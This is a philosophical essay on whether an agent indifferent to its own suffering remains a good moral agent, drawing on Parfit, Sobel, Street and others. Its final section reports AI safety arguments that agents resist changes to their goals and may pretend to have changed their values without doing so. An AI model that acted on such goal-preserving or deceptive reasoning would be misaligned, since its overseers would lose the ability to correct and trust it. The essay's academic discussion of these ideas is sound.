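# Would an agent that stopped caring about its own suffering still be a good moral agent?

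## What would it mean to stop caring about one's own suffering?

Moran (2025) points out in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that many moral traditions treat self-regard as the main obstacle to human goodness and the source of other faults. An agent that stopped caring about its own suffering but still cared about everyone else's would be free of a large part of that obstacle. It is less obvious whether it would be a good moral agent. Answering this ethical question also requires some theory of what gives people reasons to act and some psychology of pain and helping.

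Suppose someone offers an agent a pill that removes its *self-concern*, which is its motivation to prevent or end its own suffering as an aim in itself. They say the agent's concern for others won't change. Taking the pill would be *self-modification*, a deliberate change of one's own motives, feelings or values. The "earlier agent" is the agent deciding whether to take the pill, and the "altered agent" is the same agent after taking it.

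### Four changes

An agent that "stopped caring about its own suffering" could have changed in at least four different ways. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (Sobel 2011) quotes a draft in which the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguishes a painful sensation, the dislike of that sensation, and a further desire not to be in the state of having a sensation one dislikes, which he called "meta-hedonic". A pill could remove any one of these three, or it could leave them all in place and change only how the agent makes decisions.

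With *no pain*, the agent feels contact and perhaps pressure, but nothing hurts, so it has no pain to dislike or want gone. It moves its hand if it notices the smell of burning and wants to protect the hand. Otherwise it may leave the hand where it is. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inborn condition in which injury causes little or no pain, face this danger.

*Pain without unpleasantness* removes less. Pain has a sensory side (where it is, how strong it is, whether it burns or stabs) and an affective side (its unpleasantness), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pain* cites substantial evidence that the two can occur separately. This agent feels a strong burning in its palm and could describe it accurately, but doesn't mind it or want it to stop. It might still take the burning as a sign of damage and move its hand, as a driver pulls over when a warning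 light comes on. Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare condition after brain damage, report pain but seem not to mind it.

The pill in the running case is meant to produce *suffering without concern*. An agent that takes it still feels the pain of the burn, dislikes it, and may wince or jerk its arm back. Beyond that reaction, it has no wish for the pain to end. It might run its hand under the tap because it needs a working hand to drive a neighbour to hospital, but it would feel no inclination to take a painkiller sitting next to the tap unless the pain would distract it from driving.

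Finally, an agent may have *concern that is given no weight in decisions*. It feels the burn, dislikes it and badly wants it to end, but ignores that desire when deciding what to do. Reflex may still pull its hand off the stove. If the agent were holding a scalding pot above a child, though, it would hold on just as readily to save the child from a scratch as many people would to save the child from serious burns.

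A similar problem of description arises with real patients who report feeling pain but not minding it. The philosopher Adam Shriver asks what has changed in them. The sensation may be different, the dislike may be gone, the dislike may remain without the desire to avoid the pain, or the patient may attend to the pain less often. The first three possibilities resemble the changes described above. Reduced attention differs from them because an agent that rarely notices its burn probably suffers less, while an agent that gives its concern no weight may still notice the burn constantly.

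The changes also look very different to the earlier agent. Parfit observed that the desire to be out of a disliked state can be satisfied in two ways, by the sensation stopping or by the dislike stopping. Losing the desire does not satisfy it. Sobel makes this point about wanting to smell a flower, and it seems just as true of wanting a pain to end. So a pill that removed the pain, or only its unpleasantness, would satisfy the earlier agent's self-concern, much as an anaesthetic does. A pill that removed only the concern would not, because the burn would hurt as before and the agent would have stopped trying to do anything about it.

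### Is it still suffering?

*Suffering*, often caused by pain, is an experience that is bad for whoever has it and that they usually want to end. Some philosophers would say they always want it to end.

Michael Brady (2021) defines suffering more strictly. A subject suffers only if she has an unpleasant experience, consisting of a sensation and a desire that the sensation not be occurring, and at the same time desires that this experience not be occurring. A reviewer of *Suffering and Virtue* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likes that, on this account, one can relieve suffering by stopping either the sensation or the first desire. By the same logic, if the pill removes the second desire, it cures the agent's suffering, however much the burn still hurts.

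Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, reaches a similar view by a different argument. He proposes four necessary conditions for suffering: the system is conscious, it has a conscious model of itself, that model includes a state of negative value, and the system cannot step back from the state and experience it as a mere representation. One way he proposes to remove the negative value is to eliminate all of a being's preferences, so that none can go unmet. The pill has to be more selective, removing a preference about the agent's own experience while leaving its preferences about everyone else's.

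Parfit held that the bad thing about pain is the conscious state of having a sensation that one dislikes. The wish to get out of that state is a further attitude, and the state is bad with or without it, so the altered agent still suffers. Pain without unpleasantness would not be suffering on this account. In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane says it is widely held that pain is not intrinsically bad when nobody dislikes it, but he argues that even someone who accepts this can hold that pain is bad because of how it feels.

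One can also call the altered agent's burn bad without appealing to the agent's own attitudes. *Self-Interest and Self-Concern* (1997) suggests that a person's good may be easier to understand through the idea of caring for her for her sake than the reverse. What people who care about her would sensibly want for her can then differ from what she wants. A friend who saw the altered agent's hand would want it to stop hurting, whether or not the agent did.

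The definition that includes "usually" agrees with Parfit's view. If Brady is right about what "suffering" means, one could instead ask about an agent whose experiences are as unpleasant as before but who no longer wants them to end, and most of the puzzle would remain.

### Can the hurting stay when the wish goes?

A harder question is whether an agent can suffer without caring about it. In *When Pain Isn't Painful*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, David Bain describes David Armstrong's traditional account, on which calling a pain unpleasant just means that the person wants it to stop for its own sake. If so, a pill that removed the want would also remove the unpleasantness, leaving the agent with pain that isn't unpleasant. The obvious objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, is that this seems backwards, since people want a pain to stop because it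 is unpleasant.

On the other view, which Bain says many find compelling, unpleasantness is itself a motivation. An unpleasant experience moves a person to act without the help of any further desire, even a basic desire to avoid unpleasantness, so there may be no separate desire for the pill to remove. Neuroscience doesn't obviously make such a pill more plausible either. Shriver describes one brain pathway for a pain's location, intensity and type, and a second for both how unpleasant people find it and how motivated they are to avoid it.

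Neither view rules out everything the pill might do. Bain grants that other motives can override the push of an unpleasant experience, as when someone plunges a hand deeper into a freezing pool to recover a wedding ring. If other motives always overrode it, the agent's concern would have no weight in its decisions, which both views can allow. At a minimum, the pill could remove concern about suffering that hasn't started yet. Parfit noted that people can only dislike sensations they are having now, while their desires can be about later ones. Unpleasantness can't push anyone before it exists. So we can coherently imagine an agent that knows it will burn its hand tomorrow, knows how much the burn will hurt, and does nothing to avoid the pain.

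### Self-concern and concern for others

Self-concern has a recognisable feel. *Self Matters* (Guillot and O'Brien, 2022) illustrates it with a drug trial in which one participant in ten received the active drug and the rest a placebo. Halfway through, the scientists find that the drug is very likely to paralyse whoever took it. A participant who learns this feels sorry for whoever that is, but one who also learns "I took it" feels dread, which is a different kind of reaction from pity, even pity for a friend.

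Guillot and O'Brien's notion of self-concern is wider than the one the pill targets. Theirs covers harms such as paralysis and concerns what gives a person reason to care, while the pill targets only the motive of caring about one's own suffering. An agent that took the pill could still want to keep the use of its legs, finish a book or become famous, so it is less saintly than it might first seem. This also shows why self-concern differs from selfishness, a distinction Guillot and O'Brien insist on too. They add in a footnote that a person's own pain may move them directly, without any thought of the form "this is happening to me". A pill that worked only on first-person thoughts might therefore leave some of this concern in place.

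*Concern for others* is the motivation to prevent or end others' suffering for their sake. The phrase "for their sake" follows Darwall's *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002), in which caring about a person means desiring their good for its own sake and not just as a means to other ends.

Some people will doubt that the pill could leave any such motive behind, because they think everything anyone does is for their own satisfaction. Moran traces much of the appeal of this idea to a confusion between a desire being mine and a desire being about me. All of an agent's desires are its own, but only some are about the agent, and the pill is meant to remove one of those. The word "satisfaction" invites a similar confusion, because it can mean either that what someone wanted has come about or that she feels pleased. If the agent wants a stranger to recover and the stranger recovers, the desire is satisfied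 even if the agent never hears about it. People do sometimes help only to get rid of the bad feeling that another's suffering causes in them, but that motive is self-concern, so it isn't one the pill is meant to leave intact.

### Wanting to want

The earlier agent wants relief from burns, and it may also have views about that desire. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the standard vocabulary for this in a 1971 paper, summarized in Pomona College's teaching notes. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular first-order desire to move one to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and takes it, despite wanting not to act on that desire. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who would like to feel an addict's craving in order to understand his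 patients, but has no wish for the craving to move him to act.

Before taking the pill, an agent that chooses it may be somewhat like the unwilling addict. It keeps acting on its wish for relief, and it wants to stop doing so. If it would be content to keep wanting relief as long as it never acted on that want, it is closer to the doctor, and it could accept still caring about its suffering while giving that concern no weight in its decisions.

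A second-order desire can be hasty or ill-informed. *Reflective endorsement* is a stricter standard, which requires a person to approve of her motives after thinking them over with the relevant facts in view. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's work shifted over the years from the question of which desires count as a person's own towards an ideal of psychic health, in which a person identifies wholeheartedly with some of her attitudes rather than others. The altered agent might meet that ideal quite well, because it no longer has a wish for relief to struggle against.

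### A simple notation

Let S stand for the agent's own suffering and O for the total suffering of others. The agent chooses whatever makes this sum smallest:

w × S + O

w is the weight the agent puts on its own suffering. When w is 1, the agent counts its own suffering the same as anyone else's, and when w is above 1, it favours itself. The pill sets w to zero.

Setting w to zero does not set S to zero. A pill that removed pain, or only its unpleasantness, would lower S and leave w unchanged. An agent could instead suffer without being concerned about it, or be concerned but give that concern no weight in its decisions. In both cases w is zero and S is unchanged. The formula treats these two cases the same because they lead to the same choices and differ only in what the agent wants.

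The altered agent's burns can still affect its choices through O, for instance when a bandaged hand keeps it from helping someone or the sight of the injury upsets its children. If O is the same either way, the agent has no preference between its own agony and comfort. The formula is a simplification that assumes different people's suffering can be added up on a single scale and leaves out promises, projects, happiness and everything else an agent might care about.

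### Five questions in one

Whether the altered agent would still be a good moral agent depends on several questions whose answers could easily differ. The first, about rationality, is whether agony gives an agent a reason to avoid it even if the agent doesn't care. Parfit thought that it plainly does, and that any theory that bases a person's reasons on her desires must deny this. Sobel agrees that agony gives such a reason but defends desire-based theories.

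Whether to take the pill is a separate question, because the agent has to decide while it still cares about its own suffering, and its decision may depend on how much suffering the pill would add or spare, and for whom. The person offering the pill says that concern for others will survive, but the motivation to help them might depend on the self-concern that the pill removes. An agent that gives its own agony no weight may also be wronging itself by failing to respect itself, and it may be easy for others to exploit.

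It is also unclear whether the altered agent can trust its own approval of the change. It may well say it is glad it took the pill, but it will be judging the change with motives that the pill helped to shape.

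## Is it irrational to be indifferent to one's own pain?

An agent that burns its hand and, for no particular reason, doesn't take a painkiller within reach seems more obviously irrational than immoral. But David Hume's view of reason makes the charge of irrationality hard to defend. In the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "even my own acknowledged lesser good" to a greater one. Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, suggests that by "reason" Hume meant the abilities that lead people to true beliefs. A preference can't be true or false, so it can't be contrary to reason in this sense unless it rests on a mistake. The agent that has stopped caring about its suffering makes no such mistake, because it knows how much the burn hurts and that the painkiller would work.

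Parfit doubts that Hume fully believed this. Hume also said that no human quality causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than the tendency to prefer small goods soon to larger goods later. Parfit takes that to be Hume's real view and the famous remark to be a misstatement of it. A follower of Hume could reply that these are errors only when judged by the person's own calmer wishes. *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984) quotes passages in which Hume describes resolving a year ahead to choose the greater good, struggling to keep the resolution when the smaller good comes close, and perhaps regretting this weakness. Someone who never made the resolution and has no regrets wouldn't be making that kind of error.

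Modern followers of Hume defend *subjectivism about reasons*, the view that a person's reasons for action all rest on what that person desires or cares about. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, uses the term "contingent concerns" for concerns that a person happens to have and could have lacked. For example, someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to order chocolate, and it is hard to see what that reason could rest on besides the preference. Subjectivists usually count only what a person would want after learning the facts and thinking clearly, so a man who wants to drink a glass of petrol because he thinks it is water has no reason to drink it. Objectivists think that some things are worth seeking or avoiding whatever a person happens to want.

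Critics have long complained that subjectivism leaves people with too few reasons, since it implies that someone who cares nothing for morality has no reason to be moral. Many subjectivists accept this implication. Sobel points out that it is much harder to accept that someone might have no reason to avoid agony.

### The agony argument

Parfit's argument in *On What Matters* has two premises and a conclusion:

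1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid agony in their own future, whatever they now want.
2. If subjectivism is true, a person has no such reason if she doesn't now care about her future agony and avoiding it would serve none of her other present desires.
3. So subjectivism is false.

To support the second premise, Parfit imagines someone who knows that a certain event will put him in agony. Even after deliberating as well as anyone could, he has no desire to avoid it. A subjectivist seems bound to say that he has no reason to avoid it.

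Parfit considers two replies a subjectivist might make. The first is that no such person could exist, because a state isn't agony unless the person in it strongly wants to escape. Parfit answers that this is true only of agony a person is in now. On Monday, someone can know that she will be desperate for relief on Thursday and yet feel nothing about it. The second reply is that Thursday's desire already gives her a reason on Monday. Parfit answers that the subjectivists he has in mind appeal only to present desires. Edward (2022) follows him, defining subjectivism as the view that people have reason to satisfy only their present desires. Sobel complains that Parfit never argues for this restriction, although his argument depends on it.

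Sobel also questions Parfit's account of what makes agony bad. Parfit thinks it is bad to have a sensation one dislikes, but he thinks people have no reason to dislike some sensations and not others. To Sobel, this dislike sounds like the sort of attitude subjectivists have had in mind all along, since people have it for no reason and it gives them a reason to avoid something that would otherwise be neutral. Parfit insists that a dislike isn't a desire, partly because dislikes can create reasons and desires can't, but a subjectivist won't accept that desires can't create reasons.

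Sobel also makes a positive argument, which starts from the premise that agony gives a person more reason to act than a mild ache does. If so, there must be a way to compare how much she dislikes each. The natural way is to ask which experience she would rather have, judging only by how they feel, and that is a question about her preferences. Roger Crisp offers the counterexample of someone who has never been in serious pain and briefly wants to feel it for its novelty, without enjoying it. Sobel replies that this person wants the novelty, not the feeling itself.

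If Sobel is right, Parfit's argument threatens only the view that reasons come solely from a person's present motives, not the broader idea that reasons come from what people happen to be for or against. That would still be significant, because many philosophers have been drawn to subjectivism by the thought that a reason must be able to move the person who has it.

### The man who doesn't care about Tuesdays

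Parfit's best-known example of indifference to one's own pain is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. As Parfit (1995) described him in an interview, the man does not care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday, but cares equally about all the other days of his future. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Monday. In the original version of the example, he minds pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives.

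Parfit compared the man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays with people who put off an ordeal even though they know the delay will make it worse. An ordeal is no less painful, and no less one's own, because it comes later or falls on a Tuesday. Most people find the man plainly irrational, but a subjectivist who considers only the man's present desires seems to have no grounds for criticizing him.

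In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that a man who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays looks less irrational once we imagine him in detail. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, describes the two versions of the man she considers. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he is happy to have booked an agonizing operation for Tuesday, because it will spare him some lesser pain later in the week. On Tuesday he tries to cancel it, but on Monday he expected this and did what he could to prevent it. It is almost as if a new person took over his body once a week. Our discomfort may then be moral, since the man on Monday is forcing suffering on someone who will object.

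In Street's other version, the man, whom she calls Indy, stays indifferent through Tuesday. She supposes that a bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he feels detached from pain, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. He doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it is not so strange that on Monday he isn't worried about Tuesday's pain.

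Chappell objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. He may care about how his pain will feel, which happens to vary with the day. A proper test needs a man whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences are explicitly about Tuesdays. When this man is in pain on a Tuesday but thinks it is Wednesday, the pain is as agonizing as ever.

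Chappell then has Indy choose whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If necessary, the machine will brainwash him on Tuesday into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell thinks he no longer seems reasonable.

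This is a good test, but Street doesn't have to share Chappell's reaction to the man who chooses intense suffering. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, reports how Street would explain that reaction. Nearly everyone wants to avoid future agony, or has some more general desire that covers it, such as compassion for their future self. They find it hard to imagine a person without any such desire, so they wrongly conclude that everybody must have a reason to avoid agony. That could well be how the intuition arises. But people would probably find such a person just as hard to imagine if the intuition were correct, so the explanation doesn't discredit it much.

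Indy's case also does little to defend the altered agent. On Tuesdays he resembles someone whose pain has lost its unpleasantness, and it isn't odd not to worry about pain that won't be unpleasant. The pill in the running case leaves pain as unpleasant as before, so the altered agent is closer to Chappell's man, who expects the full experience and doesn't care.

### Does the altered agent contradict itself?

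One might object that the Tuesday man draws an arbitrary line between days. Michael Smith argues that the man's desires are less coherent and unified than those of someone who treats all days alike, and that subjectivists can count coherence as part of good deliberation. Parfit answers that a distinction is arbitrary only when nothing about the two things gives us a reason to treat them differently. A subjectivist who thinks that nothing about a pain itself gives anyone a reason to care about it can't object that the man's line is arbitrary.

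The dispute over Derek Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays doesn't settle the altered agent's case, because the agent gives its own suffering no weight on any day. It does treat its own suffering differently from everyone else's, and Thomas Nagel's work on altruism bears on whether that is arbitrary.

According to a traditional theory that Parfit calls the Self-interest Theory, it is irrational for anyone to do what they know will be worse for themselves, so an agent that stopped caring about its own suffering would be irrational. Parfit tests the theory on an imaginary man called Proximus, who cares more about his near future simply because it is nearer and has no regrets about this. The best objection to Proximus is that a pain is no less painful for being further in the future. But a pain is also no less painful for being someone else's, and the theory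 lets people ignore that. So a defender of the theory can't use that objection without undermining the theory.

An impartial critic can use the same argument against the altered agent. The agent would go to some trouble to spare a stranger a burnt hand, and its own burn is just as painful. This criticism depends on the claim that pain is worth preventing because it is painful, which is the kind of claim a subjectivist rejects.

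People also tend to be indifferent to their own pain once it is over, and hardly anyone considers this a fault. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. He is there for an operation that has to be done without anaesthetic, and afterwards patients are given a drug that makes them forget it. His nurse can't remember whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit would much rather have had the ten-hour operation, and he expects most people to agree. He reaches the same conclusion about pain that people remember. They would rather remember five hours of pain and have none to come than remember two hours and have another hour to come.

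Dougherty (2015), in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason*, argues that caring less about one's past pain than one's future pain is irrational because of the trade-offs it leads to. He describes a woman named Victoria, for whom five hours of past pain count the same as one hour of future pain. On Saturday she decides that five unpleasant hours of clearing trash from a riverbank would be her fair share of the work. On Sunday she does the five hours. Once they are over, they count for only as much to her as one future hour, so she starts to wonder whether she has done her share, even though nothing else about her sacrifice has changed.

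The altered agent wouldn't have this problem. If it gives its discomfort no weight either beforehand or afterwards, it has no reason to change its mind about how long to stay. Arguments from inconsistency work against people who ignore some of their own suffering, but not against an agent that ignores all of it.

In a footnote, Dougherty considers someone who gives no weight to past pain. This person would be indifferent between having had a happy childhood and having been bullied, even though a minimally decent person would want a random stranger to have had the happy one. The altered agent has this attitude to its entire life. Dougherty calls the attitude odd, which seems right, but it isn't a contradiction. If the agent is mistaken, it is mistaken about whether its own agony matters.

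### Can tomorrow's reasons count today?

Sobel agrees with Parfit that people always have a reason to avoid future agony, and he thinks subjectivists can say so. He proposes a *Reasons Transfer Principle*: if a person will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help bring it about. A person in agony on Thursday will have a reason to end it, so she has a reason on Monday to prevent it.

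Sobel argues that subjectivists can accept the transfer principle, even though it applies to people whether or not they care about it, because they already accept similar principles. Someone who has a reason to pursue a goal has a reason to take the means to it, even if she doesn't particularly care about being effective. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. Like the transfer principle, these rules don't prescribe what anyone should want in the first place. A rule that everyone must help people in distress would be different, because it might serve none of a person's own concerns. If critics still refuse to call the result subjectivism, Sobel is willing to give up the label.

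One might object that if future desires matter now, perhaps past ones do too, and a fifty-year-old has some reason to drive a fire truck because he wanted to at five. Sobel replies that the principle only gives a person reasons now based on reasons they will have later independently of it. Perhaps only "now-for-now" desires, which are desires at a given time for something at that same time, create reasons in the first place. The fifty-year-old has no such desire to drive a fire truck, so the principle gives him no reason to drive one.

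Shemmer isn't persuaded by the transfer principle. He imagines a young mountaineer who jumps from rock to rock at the edge of a cliff without a rope and says he doesn't care if he ends up in a wheelchair. Sobel would tell him that the principle serves his concerns. But the mountaineer doesn't have those concerns yet, and the dispute is about whether they should count now. Sobel also argues that a person exists over time, so her later concerns are as much hers as her present ones. Shemmer replies that his birthday in ten years is his too, but he has no reason to celebrate it today. He thinks the restriction to now-for-now desires is ad hoc, since most of what people want for its own sake lies in the future, like going dancing tonight. The principle could also be very demanding, since someone who knew that he would one day live only for money would have to start working towards that now, even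 if he couldn't see the appeal.

Shemmer also objects that the principle doesn't fit how people think about the future. People differ widely in how much they care about what will happen to them in a year or in sixty years, and uncertainty explains only part of this. They don't usually call each other irrational for these differences. Nobody gives future reasons the same weight as present ones, though that may be the only non-arbitrary rule.

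Shemmer's charge of circularity seems fair, although he admits that it would be equally circular for his own side to assume that only present concerns count. His point about weight is less damaging. The altered agent gives next year's agony no weight, and people who disagree about whether it should count for half or two-thirds as much as today's may still agree that it should count for something.

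Shemmer's view lies between Sobel's and Street's. He thinks that all reasons rest on present desires, but that people often misjudge what they care about now, because temptation or social pressure can make a passing desire look like a deep concern. So he thinks it can be rational to adopt a policy of treating future suffering as a reason, and to protect that policy as a country protects its constitution. If overturning a rule takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote against it has three-quarters of its normal force. Desires that conflict with a protected policy similarly lose some of their force, even when the person has plenty of time to think.

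His example is Ilya, a 20-year-old about to go on a two-week road trip. Ilya knows that his friends will urge him to speed and that, with them in the car, he'll underestimate how much he cares about not getting hurt. He decides in advance to treat future agony as an important reason and not to let them talk him out of it.

The mountaineer might benefit from a policy like this, since he may care more about his legs than he realizes. If the pill has worked, the altered agent wouldn't benefit, because it has no hidden concern about its own suffering for the policy to protect. On Shemmer's view, its future pain then gives it a reason to act only if the pain would affect something else it cares about.

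The altered agent is also a harder case for Sobel than the Tuesday man. In Parfit's original version, the Tuesday man will want relief when Tuesday comes. That desire will give him a reason to seek relief then, so by the principle he already has a reason on Monday to avoid the pain. The altered agent won't want relief tomorrow any more than it does today. If reasons come only from desires that can move a person to act, it will have no reason to seek relief tomorrow, and so the principle gives it no reason today. Sobel can avoid this result because he counts dislikes as a source of reasons too. The agent will dislike its burn for as long as it lasts, which gives it a reason to end the burn then and a reason to avoid it now.

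### Must someone who suffers want it to stop?

So far the argument has allowed that an agent can be in agony without wanting the agony to end. Parfit's earlier *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* rejects this, claiming that all pains, in the sense of "pain" that matters morally, are unwanted while people are having them. Parfit later distinguished disliking a sensation from wanting to be rid of it. Even then, according to Sobel, his agony argument didn't challenge the idea that people in agony necessarily want to escape it. The agony argument is about future agony because, if present agony always comes with a desire to end it, subjectivists can easily explain why people have a reason to end it.

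Suppose suffering, by definition, includes a wish for it to end. Of the four changes distinguished earlier, this rules out only *suffering without concern*, and only while the suffering is happening. With *no pain*, or with *pain without unpleasantness*, the agent isn't suffering from its burn, so the definition doesn't apply. An agent with *concern that is given no weight in decisions* still has the wish but ignores it. And any agent could still be indifferent to its future suffering.

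On this definition, the pill could at most remove the agent's concern about its future suffering. The agent would resemble the Tuesday man in Street's midnight version, except that it would be indifferent to pain on every future day, not just Tuesdays. It would calmly agree to an operation without anaesthetic and then, a minute into it, badly want the surgeon to stop. It would be less serene and easier to criticize than the agent the pill was supposed to produce. Sobel's principle would give it a reason to refuse the operation even if dislikes didn't count, because it would certainly want relief later.

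An agent that wants relief but gives that desire no weight raises a different problem for subjectivists. It wants its burn to stop hurting, so they would normally say that it has a reason to stop the pain and is ignoring that reason. Some subjectivists could avoid this conclusion. Shemmer notes that Frankfurt and others distinguish the desires a person identifies with from those that merely happen to her, and that a subjectivist can hold that only the desires she identifies with give her reasons. If the agent disowned its desire for relief, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving, it might have no reason to satisfy it. This is harder to believe about the desire to take one's hand off a stove than about a craving for a drug.

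### The painkiller by the tap

Suppose it is possible to suffer without caring, and the altered agent is standing at the tap with its burnt hand. Taking the painkiller would have no downside for the agent and make no difference to anyone else.

Parfit would say that an agent in pain has a strong reason to take a painkiller, even if it doesn't care about the pain. He has to accept that this reason may never motivate the agent, however well informed it is and however long it thinks. He could call the agent irrational for failing to respond to the reason, but he can't expect to find a contradiction in its desires. His view also doesn't imply that the agent is wrong to keep hold of a scalding pot to protect a child, because the child's safety can outweigh even a strong reason to avoid pain.

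Street has to accept that the agent has no reason to take the painkiller, no matter how bad the pain is. Shemmer has to say the same if the agent is as indifferent as it seems. This view is consistent, but it is hard to believe about someone who is in severe pain and dislikes it, and that implausibility is the best evidence for Parfit's first premise.

Sobel can agree with Parfit that the agent has a reason to take the painkiller, but he has to base that reason on a dislike that makes the agent do nothing more than wince. Many subjectivists now appeal to what a fully informed version of a person would want for her. That doesn't obviously help, because a fully informed version of the altered agent might be just as indifferent to its pain. So Sobel has to say that the dislike gives the agent a reason by itself, even if neither the agent nor its fully informed version would act on it. This view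 seems easier to accept than Street's conclusion. If it is correct, the pill leaves the agent's reason to relieve its pain unchanged, and only a pill that also removed the dislike would remove that reason.

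## Would a rational agent choose to become indifferent?

Philosophers who disagree about whether the altered agent is irrational can still agree that the earlier agent might decide about the pill by working out whether taking it would serve the agent's aims. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses "intelligence" to mean roughly this skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he allows that even Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays could be extremely good at it. An agent can be rational in this limited sense whatever its aims are, so whether it would choose the pill depends on what it cares about before taking it.

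### Gandhi's pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that he knows will make him want to kill people. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, expect him to refuse, because he doesn't want to kill people. After taking the pill, he might kill cheerfully and be glad he had changed, but that doesn't appeal to him now, because he can foresee that people would die.

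The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the underlying point about machines some years before in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which imagines an AI that could have huge amounts of pleasure if its goal system broke down. The AI judges possible futures by how far they would fulfil the goals it has now, not the goals it would have by then. It therefore regards the breakdown as a design flaw, despite the pleasure it would bring.

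*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses such reasoning to argue that advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracted them. One is a tendency to protect their *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the system wants it. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist talks it into wanting to burn them. The agent would then work against its original goal.

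An agent that makes paperclips and is considering switching to thumbtacks needs some criterion for comparing the two goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) point out in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that the agent hasn't switched yet, so it will judge both goals by the number of paperclips and will probably keep its old goal. This argument doesn't assume that agents are attached to their values or afraid of change.

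People seem more willing than this to let their values change. Bostrom's example is someone who decides to have a child, expecting to love it for its own sake, though he may not like children much when he decides. One explanation is that he already wants to become a person who cares about somebody else in that way. The earlier agent could similarly want to become selfless, which would give it a reason to take the pill that doesn't depend on how much suffering the pill would cause or prevent. That wish is what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, and the agent would have to weigh it against everything else it wants.

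Gandhi's choice is also simpler than the earlier agent's because nothing he cares about gives him a reason to take the murder pill. The earlier agent cares about its own suffering and other people's, and its pill might be bad for one of these concerns and good for the other. Gandhi also knows what his pill does. The earlier agent has only the word of the person offering the pill that its concern for others will survive, and Yudkowsky and colleagues expect an agent's values to be stable only if it can correctly predict the results of changing itself.

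### When giving up a value serves it

Even Gandhi might take the pill if the alternative were bad enough. erratio, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, imagines that Gandhi is the only person who could kill a researcher about to complete a dangerous AI. If he wants as few people as possible to die, becoming a killer could serve that aim. But a commenter on another LessWrong post, *Self-modification, morality, and drugs*, thinks Gandhi would probably refuse the pill even if someone were certain to kill twenty people otherwise, because after taking it he would go on killing for the rest of his life.

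Omohundro himself allowed some exceptions. An agent might have a peculiar goal about what its goals should be, or it might delete part of its utility function to save memory. He was more interested in an exception he credits to Carl Shulman. An agent might make itself value revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and let others see this so that they would be afraid to harm it.

Miller and colleagues develop that last idea. They think an agent will usually want to change its values only if it cares how others treat it and others can see, at least in part, what it values. If new behaviour would serve its old values better, the agent can adopt the behaviour and keep the values, but other people sometimes respond to the values themselves. In Miller and colleagues' example, no change in behaviour would be enough, because a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions will shoot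 the agent and destroy everything it values unless the agent changes its utility function.

Promises work much the same way. Suppose a rich woman will fund a clinic today if the agent promises to undergo a painful bone marrow donation for her brother next month. The agent would accept the pain to get the clinic, but not just to help the brother, so once she has paid, it will want to back out. She foresees this and doesn't pay, which leaves the agent with neither the clinic nor the pain, an outcome it likes less than having both. If it took the pill in front of her, she could trust it. By the agent's own earlier standards that might be an improvement, although permanently losing self-concern is a large sacrifice to make one promise believable.

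The pill could also protect the agent from threats. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent could make itself a poor target for blackmail by publicly changing its values so that it would hate to give in. The pill could similarly help an agent that knows where a family is hiding. Captors have less reason to torture the agent if they know that pain won't make it talk, so the pill might even reduce its suffering. But this only works if the captors know that the agent has changed. Miller and colleagues note that an agent does best if it can convince others that it has changed without really changing, so captors would have good reason to suspect a bluff and test it. They could also threaten a bystander instead, since the agent still cares about other people's pain.

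In the oddest of these cases, a paperclip maker that expects to meet enemies makes itself hate green paperclips. The enemies then make green paperclips to spite it, which produces more of what it originally wanted. An agent that wants to avoid pain can't use this trick by making itself indifferent to pain. Enemies who hurt it would waste their efforts because it wouldn't mind, but they would still cause the pain it originally wanted to avoid.

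### How the four changes look beforehand

If nobody is watching, the pill affects only how the agent feels and what it does. The earlier agent's self-concern then gives it reason to want some of the four changes and to avoid others.

An agent that cared only about its own suffering would take a pill for *no pain* or for *pain without unpleasantness*, as long as the injuries it missed didn't cause it more suffering of other kinds. *Pain without unpleasantness* looks like the better choice, because the agent would notice injuries more easily.

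*Suffering without concern* is more like Gandhi's pill. A mother offered a pill that would stop her caring about her daughter would refuse it, even though it would end her sleepless nights of worry, because her daughter would lose the person who looks after her. The earlier agent has a similar reason to refuse, because next year it would have lost the one person it could rely on to treat its burns.

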